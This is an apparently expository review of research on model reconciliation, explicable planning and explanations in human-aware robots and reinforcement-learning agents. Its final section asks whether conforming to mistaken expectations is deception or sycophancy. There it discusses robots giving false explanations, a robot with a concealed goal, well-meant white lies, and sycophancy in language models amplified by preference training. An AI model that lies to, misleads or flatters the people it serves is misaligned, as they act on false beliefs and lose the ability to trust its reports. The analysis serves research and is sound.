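A solver finds an optimal plan by looking for plans of length 0, then 1, then 2 and so on, and stopping at the first length that works. In *Explainable Planning Using Answer Set Programming*, Nguyen, Vasileiou and colleagues use this kind of logic to find explanations from which the robot can't drop any part. These are not always the shortest explanations. In the building, Ways, Lock and Key could be one, though Ways and Stairs is shorter. In *Conditional Updates of Answer Set Programming and Its Application in Explainable Planning*, Nguyen, Son and colleagues (2020) define an explanation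 more generally, as an update from the robot's program to the human's that makes the human's program entail the conclusion.

### Beliefs with weights

The probabilistic version gives each formula in KB_h a weight that reflects how certain it is. The probability of a situation is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the formulas true in it.

Suppose the commander believes, with a weight of 2 each, that the blueprint shows a solid wall and that a wall shown as solid has no opening. The robot agrees about the blueprint, but its knowledge base also contains the formulas that there is an opening and that an opening lets it in. The commander has no view about whether the robot can get in, so they give it a probability of 0.5. This would rise to 1 if they accepted both of the robot's formulas, but they give only about a 10% chance to both being true, because the blueprint counts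 against an opening. If they stop believing that a wall shown as solid has no opening, that chance rises to 50%. The explanation therefore consists of adding the robot's two formulas to the commander's beliefs and retracting the one about solid walls.

The researchers rank explanations by how much the additions raise the probability of the conclusion and how much the retractions raise the probability of the additions. They add a bonus for the probability of the added formulas and another for the probability of the retracted ones. The last bonus seems backwards because, other things being equal, it favours explanations that require people to give up what they believe most firmly.

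In tests with a limit of 500 seconds, the probabilistic method solved 132 of about 187 planning cases, while the ordinary hitting-set method solved 121. On random logic problems, the probabilistic method solved 102 of about 160 and the ordinary method solved 129. The weights were random, and the researchers left open how a robot would learn real ones.

### Finding the disagreement by talking

A robot that doesn't know the person's model can find the relevant differences by proposing a plan and listening to the objections. Dung and Son (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, use answer set programming for this. In their example, block A is on block B, and the goal is to have B on A:

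1. The robot proposes to take A off B, put A down, pick up B and stack it on A.
2. The human replies that stacking B on A is enough.
3. The robot says that it has to be holding B before it can stack it.
4. The human now suggests picking up B and stacking it.
5. The robot says that B must have nothing on top of it before it can pick it up.
6. The human accepts the robot's plan.

The human is still wrong about when the robot can take one block off another, but the conversation ends because the mistake doesn't affect the plan. The human can also reply that a proposed correction is redundant, or that the robot's plan looks impossible, and say why.

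A program played the human on 12 problems, with its model damaged in six different ways. The conversations lasted one to seven rounds. Planning took most of the computing time, which was usually a few minutes or less but exceeded an hour in one case. A real person would also have to find an optimal plan after each correction. Dung and Son assume perfect communication and honest partners, and only the human's model changes.

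### Arguing with the robot

Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, let the person argue with the agent. Either side can refute the other's arguments, using its own knowledge and anything the other has said. Only the person can ask for reasons, and only the agent can give them. A side with nothing left to add says it understands, and the dialogue ends when the person says this.

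A participant can say "I understand" without agreeing, and the agent doesn't change its knowledge base when it can't answer an objection. In the paper's example, the person argues against one of the agent's premises, the agent has no reply, and both say that they understand. The agent's arguments are then added to the person's knowledge base, and whatever conflicts with them is removed. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every finished dialogue succeeds in this sense.

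The person's knowledge base here represents what they think the agent knows, not what they themselves believe. Someone can learn exactly why the robot considers the drawer open and still know that it is closed, so the dialogue would end successfully even though the robot is wrong.

To test the method, the researchers asked people to find out why a household robot called Roomie was offline. Of the 97 who finished, 49 received a single explanation and 48 could choose further questions from a list:

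| | Single explanation | Dialogue | Dialogue, one question only | Dialogue, more than one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 49 | 48 | 11 | 37 |
| Comprehension (out of 4) | 0.30 | 2.60 | 1.18 | 3.02 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.94 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 3.74 |

The differences between the two main groups were statistically significant, but the comprehension scores are hard to interpret. Each of the four test questions had four possible answers, so guessing would give an average score of 1. The group with a single explanation scored far below that, which suggests that what they were told misled them. The test covered four faults, and the people who asked more questions heard about more of them. A fairer comparison would have given the single-explanation group the same information at once. Participants also chose how many questions to ask, so those who asked more may simply have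 been more interested.

The computer experiments have a similar problem. Vasileiou and colleagues measure understanding by how similar the two knowledge bases become, and by this measure dialogue did better than a single explanation in 62 of 64 settings. But a minimal explanation is meant to leave most differences in place, so the measure favours whichever method conveys more information. The longest dialogues had more than 500 moves.

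### When the person corrects the robot

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* goes further, because the user's objections change the robot's model. The robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. After it explains why it can't do something, the user can accept the explanation or object:

- If the robot has the state of something wrong, the user might say, "But the microwave is open!" A language model finds the matching fact in the robot's world model and overwrites it, which can make blocked actions available again.
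- If the robot hasn't registered an object, a model that can interpret images looks for it in the camera picture and suggests how to move the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, the robot adds the object to its world model, and the user steers the gripper to it to show where it is.

The user can correct only what the robot believes about the current scene. Teaching it a new kind of object or a new skill usually takes an expert.

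In tests on 16 situations, each run three times, the system's suggestions for recovery were right 78% of the time. That figure is the average of marks given by an author and by the language model that had written the answers, and the two largely agreed. The researchers suspect that the image model is bad at spatial reasoning. After they corrected the real robot's beliefs about a cup and a thermos flask, it picked up both. They have not yet tested the system with users.

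For facts such as the state of the microwave door, this system assumes that the user is always right, just as the basic method assumes that the robot is. A robot could instead weigh the user's word against its own sensors. Suppose that the sensors are right about the door 90% of the time and the user 97%, that their errors are independent, and that the door is equally likely beforehand to be open or closed. If the user says it is open and the sensors indicate that it is closed, the odds that it is open are 0.97 × 0.10 to 0.03 × 0.90, a probability of about 78%. The robot might still check the door again before reaching inside.

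### When the stated goal is wrong

The robot's goal can also be mistaken, because the person who sets it relies on their own idea of what the robot will do. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) study goals given as a reward function, a rule that awards the robot points for its behaviour. A person chooses a reward function that would produce the behaviour they want if M^R_h, their model of the robot, were correct. If it is wrong, the robot can earn the most points by doing something they didn't want.

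In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the person has mixed them up. The person rewards the robot for pressing the switch they think is safe, so it presses the unsafe one. A reward that led the robot to the safe state would look wrong to the person. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward for the robot to recover. The example depends on rewarding a switch press, though. If the person could reward the robot for reaching the safe state, the same reward would work in both the person's model and the robot's.

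Their method uses the stated reward as evidence of what the person expects, which consists of states the robot should reach and states it should avoid:

1. Find the best ways to earn the reward in M^R_h.
2. Treat every state that all of them visit as a possible goal, and every state that none of them visits as possibly forbidden.
3. Look in M^R for behaviour that reaches all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states.
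4. If there is none, ask about the states that stand in the way, for example "Do I need to avoid this place?", and try again.

Suppose the hotel staff expect the linen robot to cross the lobby, and one evening the lobby is closed. None of the expected routes used the service corridor, so the corridor counts as possibly forbidden. The robot would ask about it before going in, and the staff could mention the glassware. On other evenings the robot would keep crossing the lobby carpet, because the search in step 3 doesn't account for effort.

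Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid, from 3 × 3 to 12 × 12 cells. On average it asked between 1.4 and about 14 questions and took less than four minutes. An existing method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. Another existing method, which tries to infer the true reward, produced behaviour that broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, but Mechergui and Sreedharan had replaced its main calculation with a simpler one.

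Their own method guarantees that the robot never breaks an expectation, provided that it knows M^R_h and that the person chose the reward correctly for that model and answers every question correctly. In the tests, a program supplied the answers. The published equations require only that the robot visit each goal state at least zero times, which any behaviour satisfies, so a working version has to set a small positive minimum.

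## Do these methods work for policies learned by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a robot or a program) can learn how to behave without anyone writing a planning model for it. It tries actions, receives a reward after each one and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy's return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less.

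Policies learned by reinforcement learning cause two problems for model reconciliation. First, the agent may store only a policy, often as a neural network, so there is no list of preconditions and effects to compare with M^R_h. Second, the network's internal features may not match concepts people have words for, and Sreedharan and colleagues note in their book that explanations require a shared vocabulary. Model-free reconciliation avoids the first problem by learning from people's labels, but its designers still have to write the messages.

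### Learning which behaviour people expect

Explicable behaviour is easier to carry over than explanation, because the agent only needs a score for how expected its behaviour is. Gong and Zhang get it from people's choices of the more expected of two behaviours. The agent then maximises

return − λ · D_KL(p_R ‖ p_h),

where p_R gives the probability of each sequence of states and actions under the agent's policy, and p_h gives the probability that the person assigns to it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is 0 when they match. The weight λ does the same job as w in the objective for explicable plans.

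To calculate p_h directly, the agent would need to know which actions the person expects and what they think each action leads to. Gong and Zhang show that a single "surrogate reward" for each step is enough:

u = log(probability the person gives to the action) + log(probability they give to its outcome).

Suppose a person thinks that a self-driving car will brake with a probability of 0.8, and that braking will slow it with a probability of 0.9. A step in which the car brakes and slows down has a score u of log(0.8 × 0.9) = −0.33, and one in which it brakes and skids has a score of log(0.8 × 0.1) = −2.53. The method assumes that when people pick the more expected of two behaviours, they choose each with a probability proportional to e^u, so this person would pick slowing down 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 90% of the time. A neural network learns u from many such choices, without having to separate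 the person's beliefs about actions from their beliefs about outcomes.

The full objective also gives the agent bonuses for randomness in its policy and in its surroundings. The second bonus draws the agent to places where its choices matter less, because its path there is more likely to match the expected one even if its policy doesn't. People might still find it odd for a robot to seek out such places.

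### Pits, ice and sand

Gong and Zhang first tested the method on four simulated maps, with a program playing a person who has false beliefs about the terrain. On the first two maps, the person thinks the agent is likely to fall into a pit if it goes near. On the other two, the person thinks the agent slips on ice and copes well with sand. In fact, the agent is good on ice, while sand traps it on the third map and only slows it on the fourth.

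The published explicability scores are positive, although the negative of a divergence can't be above zero, and they follow the returns closely. They appear to include the returns, so the last two columns here are the published scores minus the returns. Zero would be a perfect match with the person's expectations:

| Map | Return, ordinary learner | Return, explicable learner | Match with expectations, ordinary | Match with expectations, explicable |
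|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pit | 97.46 | 95.53 | −4.89 | −0.66 |
| 2. Pit, two ways round | 95.65 | 94.07 | −4.65 | −1.97 |
| 3. Ice or impassable sand | 94.47 | 96.80 | −2.59 | −2.08 |
| 4. Ice or slow sand | 93.27 | 92.37 | −2.50 | −0.20 |

The explicable learner made a detour on the pit maps. On maps 3 and 4, it was expected to take the sand. It did so on map 4, where this was only slightly worse for it, but took the ice on map 3, where the sand would have trapped it.

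A learner guided only by the simulated person's answers matched expectations almost perfectly on maps 3 and 4, but its returns there were −50.76 and 26.52. Another method learned one policy from the task reward and one from the answers, then multiplied their probabilities. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the product weights both actions equally. The method therefore had no guidance where the task and the expectation conflicted, and its return on map 3 was −178.76.

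### The driving study

Gong and Zhang then tested the method on people, using a simulated car on a sleety motorway when the car in front suddenly slows. Of the 14 valid participants in the training phase, 12 expected braking to work well in the sleet, which it didn't. Their choices between pairs of clips trained the surrogate reward. Eleven new participants then rated three learned behaviours from 1 to 10. The returns come from Gong and Zhang's appendix:

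| Learner | Behaviour | Average rating | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Changes lanes at once | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| People's answers only | Brakes and stays in lane | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Explicable | Brakes, then changes lanes | 7.6 | 11.0 |

The task reward was based on participants' views on what matters in driving, such as keeping a distance from the car in front. The immediate lane change scored best on this reward, but people rated it lowest, which fits the idea that they overestimated how well the brakes worked.

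The evidence is thin, though. It comes from one traffic situation and 33 ratings, and the only reported test shows that the three averages are not all equal (p = 0.037), but not which ones differ. People also rated how much they liked the behaviour, and braking before steering away may simply have looked like careful driving, whether or not anyone expected it.

### Limiting what the agent gives up

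A designer can't easily tell from λ how much return the agent will sacrifice, because the return and the divergence are on different scales. Gong and Zhang set it by hand for each task. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, replace the weight with a limit. Their agent looks for the policy with the highest return in M^R_h, on the condition that from every state s

return of the policy in M^R ≥ δ · best possible return in M^R.

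The designer chooses δ, a number between 0 and 1. The method needs both models in full, so it is a planning method for problems with random outcomes. It measures how expected a policy is by the policy's return in the person's model.

In one example, a sure-footed robot walks along a cliff, but the person thinks it might slip near the edge. The best return is 94 and the longest sensible detour earns 90, so Hanni and colleagues suggest a δ of about 0.957 (90/94). The robot can then keep away from the edge, as the person expects, but can't wander indefinitely.

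This limit keeps the average return from falling too low, but a policy with a high average return can still be unsafe. In the small version of the cliff world, a fall carries a penalty of 100. If the same penalty applied here, a policy that earned 94 when it succeeded but fell 2% of the time would have an average return of about 0.98 × 94 − 0.02 × 100 = 90.1 and would pass the test. Hanni and colleagues assume that unsafe behaviour leads to a low return, and leave criteria that consider the variability of behaviour to future work.

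The condition must hold from every state, and a policy that looks best to the person from one state may not look best from another. There can therefore be several solutions, none better than another from every state. To find them all, the search starts from the agent's own best policy and makes it worse one action at a time, abandoning a branch when it breaks the limit. A cliff world with only 16 states and four actions has 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, policies. With δ at 0.90, the search evaluated about 149,000 of them and found all three solutions in 90 minutes. A greedy version found one solution in about a second, after evaluating 19 policies.

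The researchers also ran the method on a real robot that had to bring a napkin to someone at a table. The person expected the robot to put it beside their plate, and didn't realise that a vase of water restricted the robot's arm. The robot's own best plan was to leave the napkin by the vase. With the limit δ at 0.85, the robot drove its base round to the person's side and put the napkin by the plate. With δ at 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way first. The experiment shows how the robot's behaviour changes with the limit, but not what people thought of either plan.

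### Continuous movement and separate safety limits

*Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) combines the learned surrogate reward with explicit limits. The agent maximises its total surrogate reward while keeping its task return above one threshold and its expected safety cost below another. Because safety is measured separately, the designer can limit harm directly. The method also tries to stay within the limits during learning, when the agent is most likely to do something dangerous. It drops Gong and Zhang's two bonuses for randomness, which need their own weights.

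In one simulation, the person wants the agent to keep away from fragile vases but doesn't know that some areas of the floor are hazardous. Learners without a safety limit went through the hazardous areas, whereas the agent trained with the new method avoided both the hazards and the vases. In another, the person expects the agent to press two buttons before going to its goal, but the agent's own best policy is to go straight there. With the new method, the agent pressed one button on the way.

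In the next experiment, a robot arm had to pass a cup to someone who expected it close by, with a full glass in between. A learner with a safety limit but only a weighted trade-off picked up the glass, moved it across the table and then delivered the cup. The new method had the robot push the glass aside with its arm, which took less movement. This is the better result under the objective, but a robot shoving a full glass might startle a diner more than a cup placed a little too far away.

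In all these tests, the researchers assumed a surrogate reward instead of learning one from people. The 2025 work extends the method to continuous movement and neural-network policies, but the human evidence for this approach still comes from the driving study.

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) also describes training an "explicable" policy. Its agent earns a bonus when a model of human inference can infer the agent's goal from its actions. In the 2018 taxonomy, this is legibility. The paper reports that people in its experiments often had trouble inferring an agent's intentions from its behaviour.

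### Explaining by changing the environment

To explain a learned policy, a system can alter the agent's environment and see when the agent starts to behave as the person expected. Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, use the example of a taxi that sets off away from its passenger because it needs fuel. The observer, who doesn't know about the fuel, expects it to drive straight to the passenger. The search goes as follows:

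1. Let the taxi drive through walls, and train it again. It still goes to the fuel station first, so the walls aren't the reason.
2. Put the walls back, let the taxi drive without fuel, and train it again. It now goes straight to the passenger.
3. Tell the observer about the need for fuel.

This method changes the agent's environment until the expected behaviour appears. Unlike model reconciliation, it doesn't need M^R_h, so the observer only has to say what they expected. The possible changes, or "transforms", include dropping a precondition, ignoring some of an action's effects and treating a random outcome as certain. The method searches for the sequence of changes that produces the expected behaviour while altering the environment least.

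A change that produces the expected behaviour may not match what the observer actually believes. Someone who thought the tank was full would also expect the taxi to go straight to the passenger, and telling them that taxis need fuel wouldn't help because they already know that. Finkelstein and colleagues also point out that some mapping can always make two policies match, so the designer has to supply changes that mean something to people.

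The method is slow because the agent has to learn again after every change. The agents trained for 600,000 to a million episodes in each environment. To save time, the researchers started each new round of training from the policy the agent had already learned, and tested changes in groups. If removing all the walls makes no difference, there is little reason to test each wall separately, although this shortcut can miss the smallest explanation.

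The researchers tested the method in 12 simulated environments, with up to three changes per explanation. The full search reproduced more of the expected behaviour than any other version, but in one environment it took more than seven times as long as the fastest version. In every single-agent environment, the fastest version still matched the expected action in at least 84% of the relevant states, on average. The observers were programs that planned perfectly with incomplete information. The researchers left testing with people and translating the changes into ordinary language to later work.

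Retraining in this way would be impractical for an agent built on a large language model. A designer could instead edit the model's task description and check whether its plan changes, but this would not show the effects of what the model learned in training.

### Explaining in the person's own words

The taxi's environment already has a variable for fuel, but a program that plays a video game from the pixels on the screen may have no such variables. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) let the user supply a vocabulary of concepts. The system trains a classifier for each concept to recognise whether it is present in a given state.

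They use *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a character collects keys and jewels and avoids enemies. Suppose the user asks why the character didn't walk left, where there is a skull that would kill it. The system tries the user's suggestion in a simulator, finds the action that fails, and looks for the missing precondition:

1. It lists the concepts that are absent when the action fails, for example "no skull on the left", "holding the key" and "on a ladder".
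2. It samples other states in which the character can walk left.
3. It crosses off any concept that is absent in one of those states. The character can walk left without the key and without being on a ladder, so only "no skull on the left" remains.

The explanation is that walking left is possible only when there is no skull on the left. If the system rules out every concept, the user's vocabulary doesn't contain the reason, and the user has to add more concepts.

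When the user's suggestion would work but cost more than the agent's plan, the system explains why by looking for concepts that guarantee a minimum cost for an action. Suppose pushing a box over a pink square always costs at least 10, and the agent's plan costs 30. If the suggestion includes four such pushes, it costs at least 40, so the system can show that it is worse without working out its exact cost.

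### How confident the system can be

A concept may survive the crossing-off by luck, so the system also calculates the probability that it really is a precondition. Let q be the probability of this before sampling, and let f be the share of all states in which the concept is present. If the concept is a precondition, it must be present in every state where the action works. If it isn't, and the samples are independent, it will be present in all n of them with a probability of fⁿ. With a perfect classifier, Bayes' rule gives

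q / (q + (1 − q) · fⁿ).

For q = 0.1, the probability rises as follows:

| States sampled | Concept present in 60% of states | Concept present in 98% of states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

Ten samples are nearly conclusive for the first concept but provide almost no evidence about the second. If the skull is on the left in only 2% of states, the system needs far more samples to establish with confidence that the skull matters. Classifier errors add to the uncertainty.

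Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge* and on versions of *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle, and ran user studies on whether people found such explanations useful. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the method works only if preconditions and costs can be described with high-level concepts, which may not be possible in more complex environments.

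The explanation also describes the game rather than the network. It shows that walking left would kill the character, but the network may have avoided that move for another reason, such as a tendency to go right at the start of every room. A user who concludes that the network has learned to avoid skulls may wrongly expect it to avoid the next one.

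## Is conforming to a mistaken expectation a kind of deception or sycophancy?

When a robot behaves as someone wrongly expects, it gives them another reason to keep believing something false. Sreedharan and colleagues raise this problem in their 2020 paper on the Bayesian observer. An observer can't tell whether the robot's behaviour is leading them to a true conclusion or a false one, so the methods that make a robot easy to understand can also mislead people. Explicable planning is most useful when the observer hasn't considered the robot's real model and the robot can't describe it. The robot then keeps to plans that are optimal in a model the observer does believe, which reinforces that belief. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that one could see this as deception, and add that one could call it a white lie because it is meant only to ease the interaction.

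Suppose a commander is 90% sure that a corridor is free of rubble and thinks there is a 10% chance of having misunderstood the robot. The commander expects the robot to use the corridor with a probability of 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The corridor does contain rubble, but the robot climbs over it to match the commander's expectation. The commander sees only the robot's position on a map and becomes about 99% sure that the corridor is clear (0.72/(0.72 + 0.01)).

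The paper also defines a deception score, which is higher the less the observer believes in the robot's real model. If the observer never considered that model, their belief in it is 0 whatever the robot does, so a baffling plan scores as high as an explicable one. The score measures how wrong the observer is, not how much the robot contributed to the error. The case for calling an explicable plan a lie therefore has to rest on how much the plan raises the observer's confidence in the mistaken model, here from 90% to 99%.

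Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which the robot picks, from the plans that are optimal in its own model, the one closest to what the person expects. They say such a robot lies only by omission. The hotel's linen robot would take the service corridor instead of crossing the carpeted lobby, and the staff would be surprised enough to ask why. It would conform only when this took no extra effort, as on the six driving problems where the explicable plan was already optimal. Some false beliefs would still go uncorrected. If two routes were equally good and the staff wrongly thought one was closed, the robot would take the other, and they would never learn of their mistake.

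### In the robot's defence

An explicable plan has to work in M^R, so the linen does arrive by the route the staff see. People also often adjust to each other's expectations without anyone calling it lying. A sure-footed robot that keeps away from a cliff edge because an onlooker is nervous is being considerate, and the onlooker probably wouldn't mind learning the reason.

This defence is strongest when the robot conforms to a preference and weakest when it conforms to a mistake that someone will act on. The onlooker loses little by still thinking that the robot might slip, but the commander may act on the mistake and send people into the corridor.

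The requirement that the plan reach the robot's goal also protects people less than it seems to, because the person may be mistaken about what that goal is. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati imagine a robot that a commander sends to photograph a swimming pool. The robot takes exactly the route the commander expects, but its real aim is to relax by the pool. Its plan still counts as explicable, because explicability compares only plans.

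### Explanations that omit or replace the truth

In the same example, the robot can instead explain its best route, which looks roundabout because rubble blocks the direct ways to the pool:

| What the robot tells the commander | Updates | True? |
|---|---|---|
| There is rubble in two places | 2 | Yes |
| There is no door between the engine room and the pool | 1 | No |
| Rubble blocks that door | 1 | No |
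| A monster is in the way | 1 | No |

The true explanation is minimally complete, so it doesn't correct the commander's other mistakes. Later, the commander notices that a wall by the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. The robot has to add that this route is blocked too. Chakraborti and Kambhampati say that a designer would have to program deception on purpose, except for the omissions in minimal explanations.

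The other three explanations break a rule from the 2017 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues that every update must agree with the robot's own model. They noted that dropping the rule would let a planner deceive people. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the denial of the door a "lie of omission" because it removes something from the robot's model, though most people would call it a plain lie. They also point out that without the rule, the plan needn't be optimal for the robot. The robot could then make any plan look like the best one.

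In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues remark that telling the truth may be easier than lying, because a search for lies has to cover far more possible models than a search for true explanations. That is a weak safeguard, since the search tries the smallest sets of updates first, so it can find a short lie before a longer true explanation. If the two models differ in 10 ways, finding a true explanation with two updates takes up to 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 checks. If there are 40 single changes the robot could lie about, finding a lie with one update takes at most 1 + 40 = 41 checks.

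Some of the lies proposed for AI systems are well-meant. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest in their book that a simple untruth might spare a teammate an explanation that takes too long to follow. They also warn that the robot may have a faulty sensor or have overlooked something, and that people may judge a robot that chose to lie more harshly than one that made an honest mistake.

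### Which lies people accepted

To find out what people think of such lies, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine searching a building after an earthquake. For 49 of them the teammate was another person, and for 48 it was a robot. The other 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards a human teammate. All of them rated on a five-point scale whether each of three tricks was acceptable:

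| Trick | Response | If the teammate would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that an area has already been searched, to steer the teammate elsewhere | Split between agreement and disagreement in all three groups | Little change |
| Saying that one door is blocked instead of listing all the rubble | Mostly favourable, with about 60% in favour when the listener was a robot | Support disappeared, except when the listener was a robot |
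| Blocking the teammate's path so that they have to unlock a useful door | Undecided when both were people, about 60% in favour when the teammate was a robot | Support fell |

In an earlier version, *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that people approve of lying for the greater good but are reluctant to lie if they would be caught, unless the victim is a robot. Opinions on the first trick hardly changed, which doesn't fit this conclusion.

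Participants were more tolerant of lies told to robots than of lies told by robots. Across all the questions, they judged a robot that misled a person much as they judged a person who did so. The ratings were also divided, with many people clearly for or clearly against.

The study is only weak evidence that people would accept being deceived. Nobody in it was lied to, and the questions were worded on the assumption that the trick helped the team or served its purpose better. None of the tricks was an explicable plan. The closest was the blocked path, which, like an explicable plan, misleads without words, but participants were asked whether it was fine to provide "untrue information" even though the scenario contained no message.

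Participants were much more favourable to an explanation that was true but that the speaker hadn't used in planning, such as "the left and right halves aren't connected". Only 15% opposed it when both teammates were people. This suggests that people care more about whether an explanation is accurate than whether it describes how the speaker made the plan.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the robot's position with that of doctors, whose practice of hiding bad news from patients once had wide support but now has less. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, they recommend that designers either leave deception out or get people's consent to it in advance. Consent would be simple to arrange for explicable plans. A hotel could tell its staff once that the robot sometimes takes a longer route to match what they expect, and they would no longer treat its route as evidence of which way is quicker.

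### Sycophancy in language models

A language model can also fit its behaviour to what a person believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as a tendency to give responses that match a user's stated or implied beliefs, often at the expense of truth. The planning papers on deception don't mention sycophancy, so comparing deception with sycophancy is an inference.

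The same paper cites several measurements of sycophancy rates. Fanous and colleagues found sycophancy in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. In other work, a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

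Models can also agree with people about their conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When an online community had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side in 51% of cases. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which newer models have since replaced, so current rates may differ.

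Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, who received either a sycophantic reply about a conflict or one that disagreed with them. The table gives the difference that sycophancy made:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
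| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict from the participant's life, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

All six differences were significant. Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed source changed the effect, so labelling a reply as AI-written did not protect people. The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, and the outcome measured was what people said they would do, not what they did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint that participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

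Those preferences are probably one cause of the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns which kind they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that these people often prefer sycophantic answers to correct ones. It also describes how, if answers that endorse the user's view already tend to earn a higher reward, training makes them more common.

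In a simplified account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β · reward), where β is the strength of the training. Suppose that before training, a model agrees with the user half the time and corrects them the other half, and that agreement earns 0.5 more reward. At β = 4, the odds of agreement become e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the model agrees 88% of the time. A small preference among the people comparing answers can therefore become a strong tendency in the model.

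*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can fix sycophancy, though this is a theoretical claim. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) lists several methods that aim to reduce sycophancy by changing the data or the training. It also notes that earlier evidence on its causes was mostly observational and often didn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

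### What each system gives up

The linen robot gives up efficiency to conform to the hotel staff's expectations, but it still does its job. A sycophantic model gives up accuracy, which is usually what the user came for. The staff are also wrong only about the robot, whereas a chatbot's user may be wrong about a medical fact or about who should apologise.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) describes "premise endorsement", a subtler form of sycophancy in which a model accepts a flawed assumption and builds on it without checking or correcting it. Explicable planning is closer to this form. When the linen robot crosses the lobby, it acts on the staff's assumption without stating it. Telling the staff that the lobby is quicker would correspond to the more obvious form of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a false claim. Among the planning methods, only false explanations correspond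 to that form.

### Whether the system represents the mistake

A robot that has both M^R and M^R_h can list every point on which the person is wrong according to M^R. This makes the charge of deception stronger for the robot than for a system without such a list, like a robot that learns from people's labels.

Language models often have the correct answer available. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) examines agreement only when the model gives the right answer to a neutral prompt. This shows that the model can produce the answer, but not that it has a record of this particular user being mistaken. A model may also conform because it is unsure, so *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures conformity as a function of the model's uncertainty.

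A language model's assumptions about its users may be wrong. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), models gave users high scores for seeking validation, averaging above 0.72. This matched what people expect when they ask another person, but not what they expect from an AI. Unlike the linen robot, which conforms to the staff's mistaken model of it, these chatbots may be conforming to their own mistaken model of their users. Cheng and colleagues' participants still preferred the flattering replies, so people may reward something other than what they expect from an AI.

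### Whether the system can correct the mistake

A planner such as MEGA chooses between conforming and explaining using a trade-off weight that its designer sets. If it leaves a false belief in place, the designer decided how much correcting that belief was worth. AI sycophancy involves no such setting. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) contrasts it with human sycophancy, which is deliberate, and attributes it to a system's architecture, training data and objectives. A language model can often state the correct answer, but its training needn't include any step that weighs correcting the user against agreeing.

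*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) proposes calling language models "complacent" instead of "sycophantic", because a sycophant is a person who seeks an advantage and language models have no interests to advance. By the same reasoning, an explicable robot isn't a sycophant, since it gains nothing from the staff's approval. The objection matters less for deception, because a robot's designers can intend to mislead people even if the robot can't.

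Deception and sycophancy overlap most when a robot learns from people's reactions. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) warns that without a model of the person's beliefs, a system may give whatever explanations users find satisfying, whether or not they are true. The paper calls this lies and deception, but it could also fairly be called sycophancy.

Gong and Zhang's method for learning explicable behaviour resembles the training of language models too, because both learn from people's choices between pairs. Gong and Zhang's participants chose the behaviour they expected more, and the people who rate language models choose the answer they think is better. The simulated maps showed that an agent that learns only from such choices can match a person's false beliefs and do badly at its task, so Gong and Zhang's method also counts the task reward.
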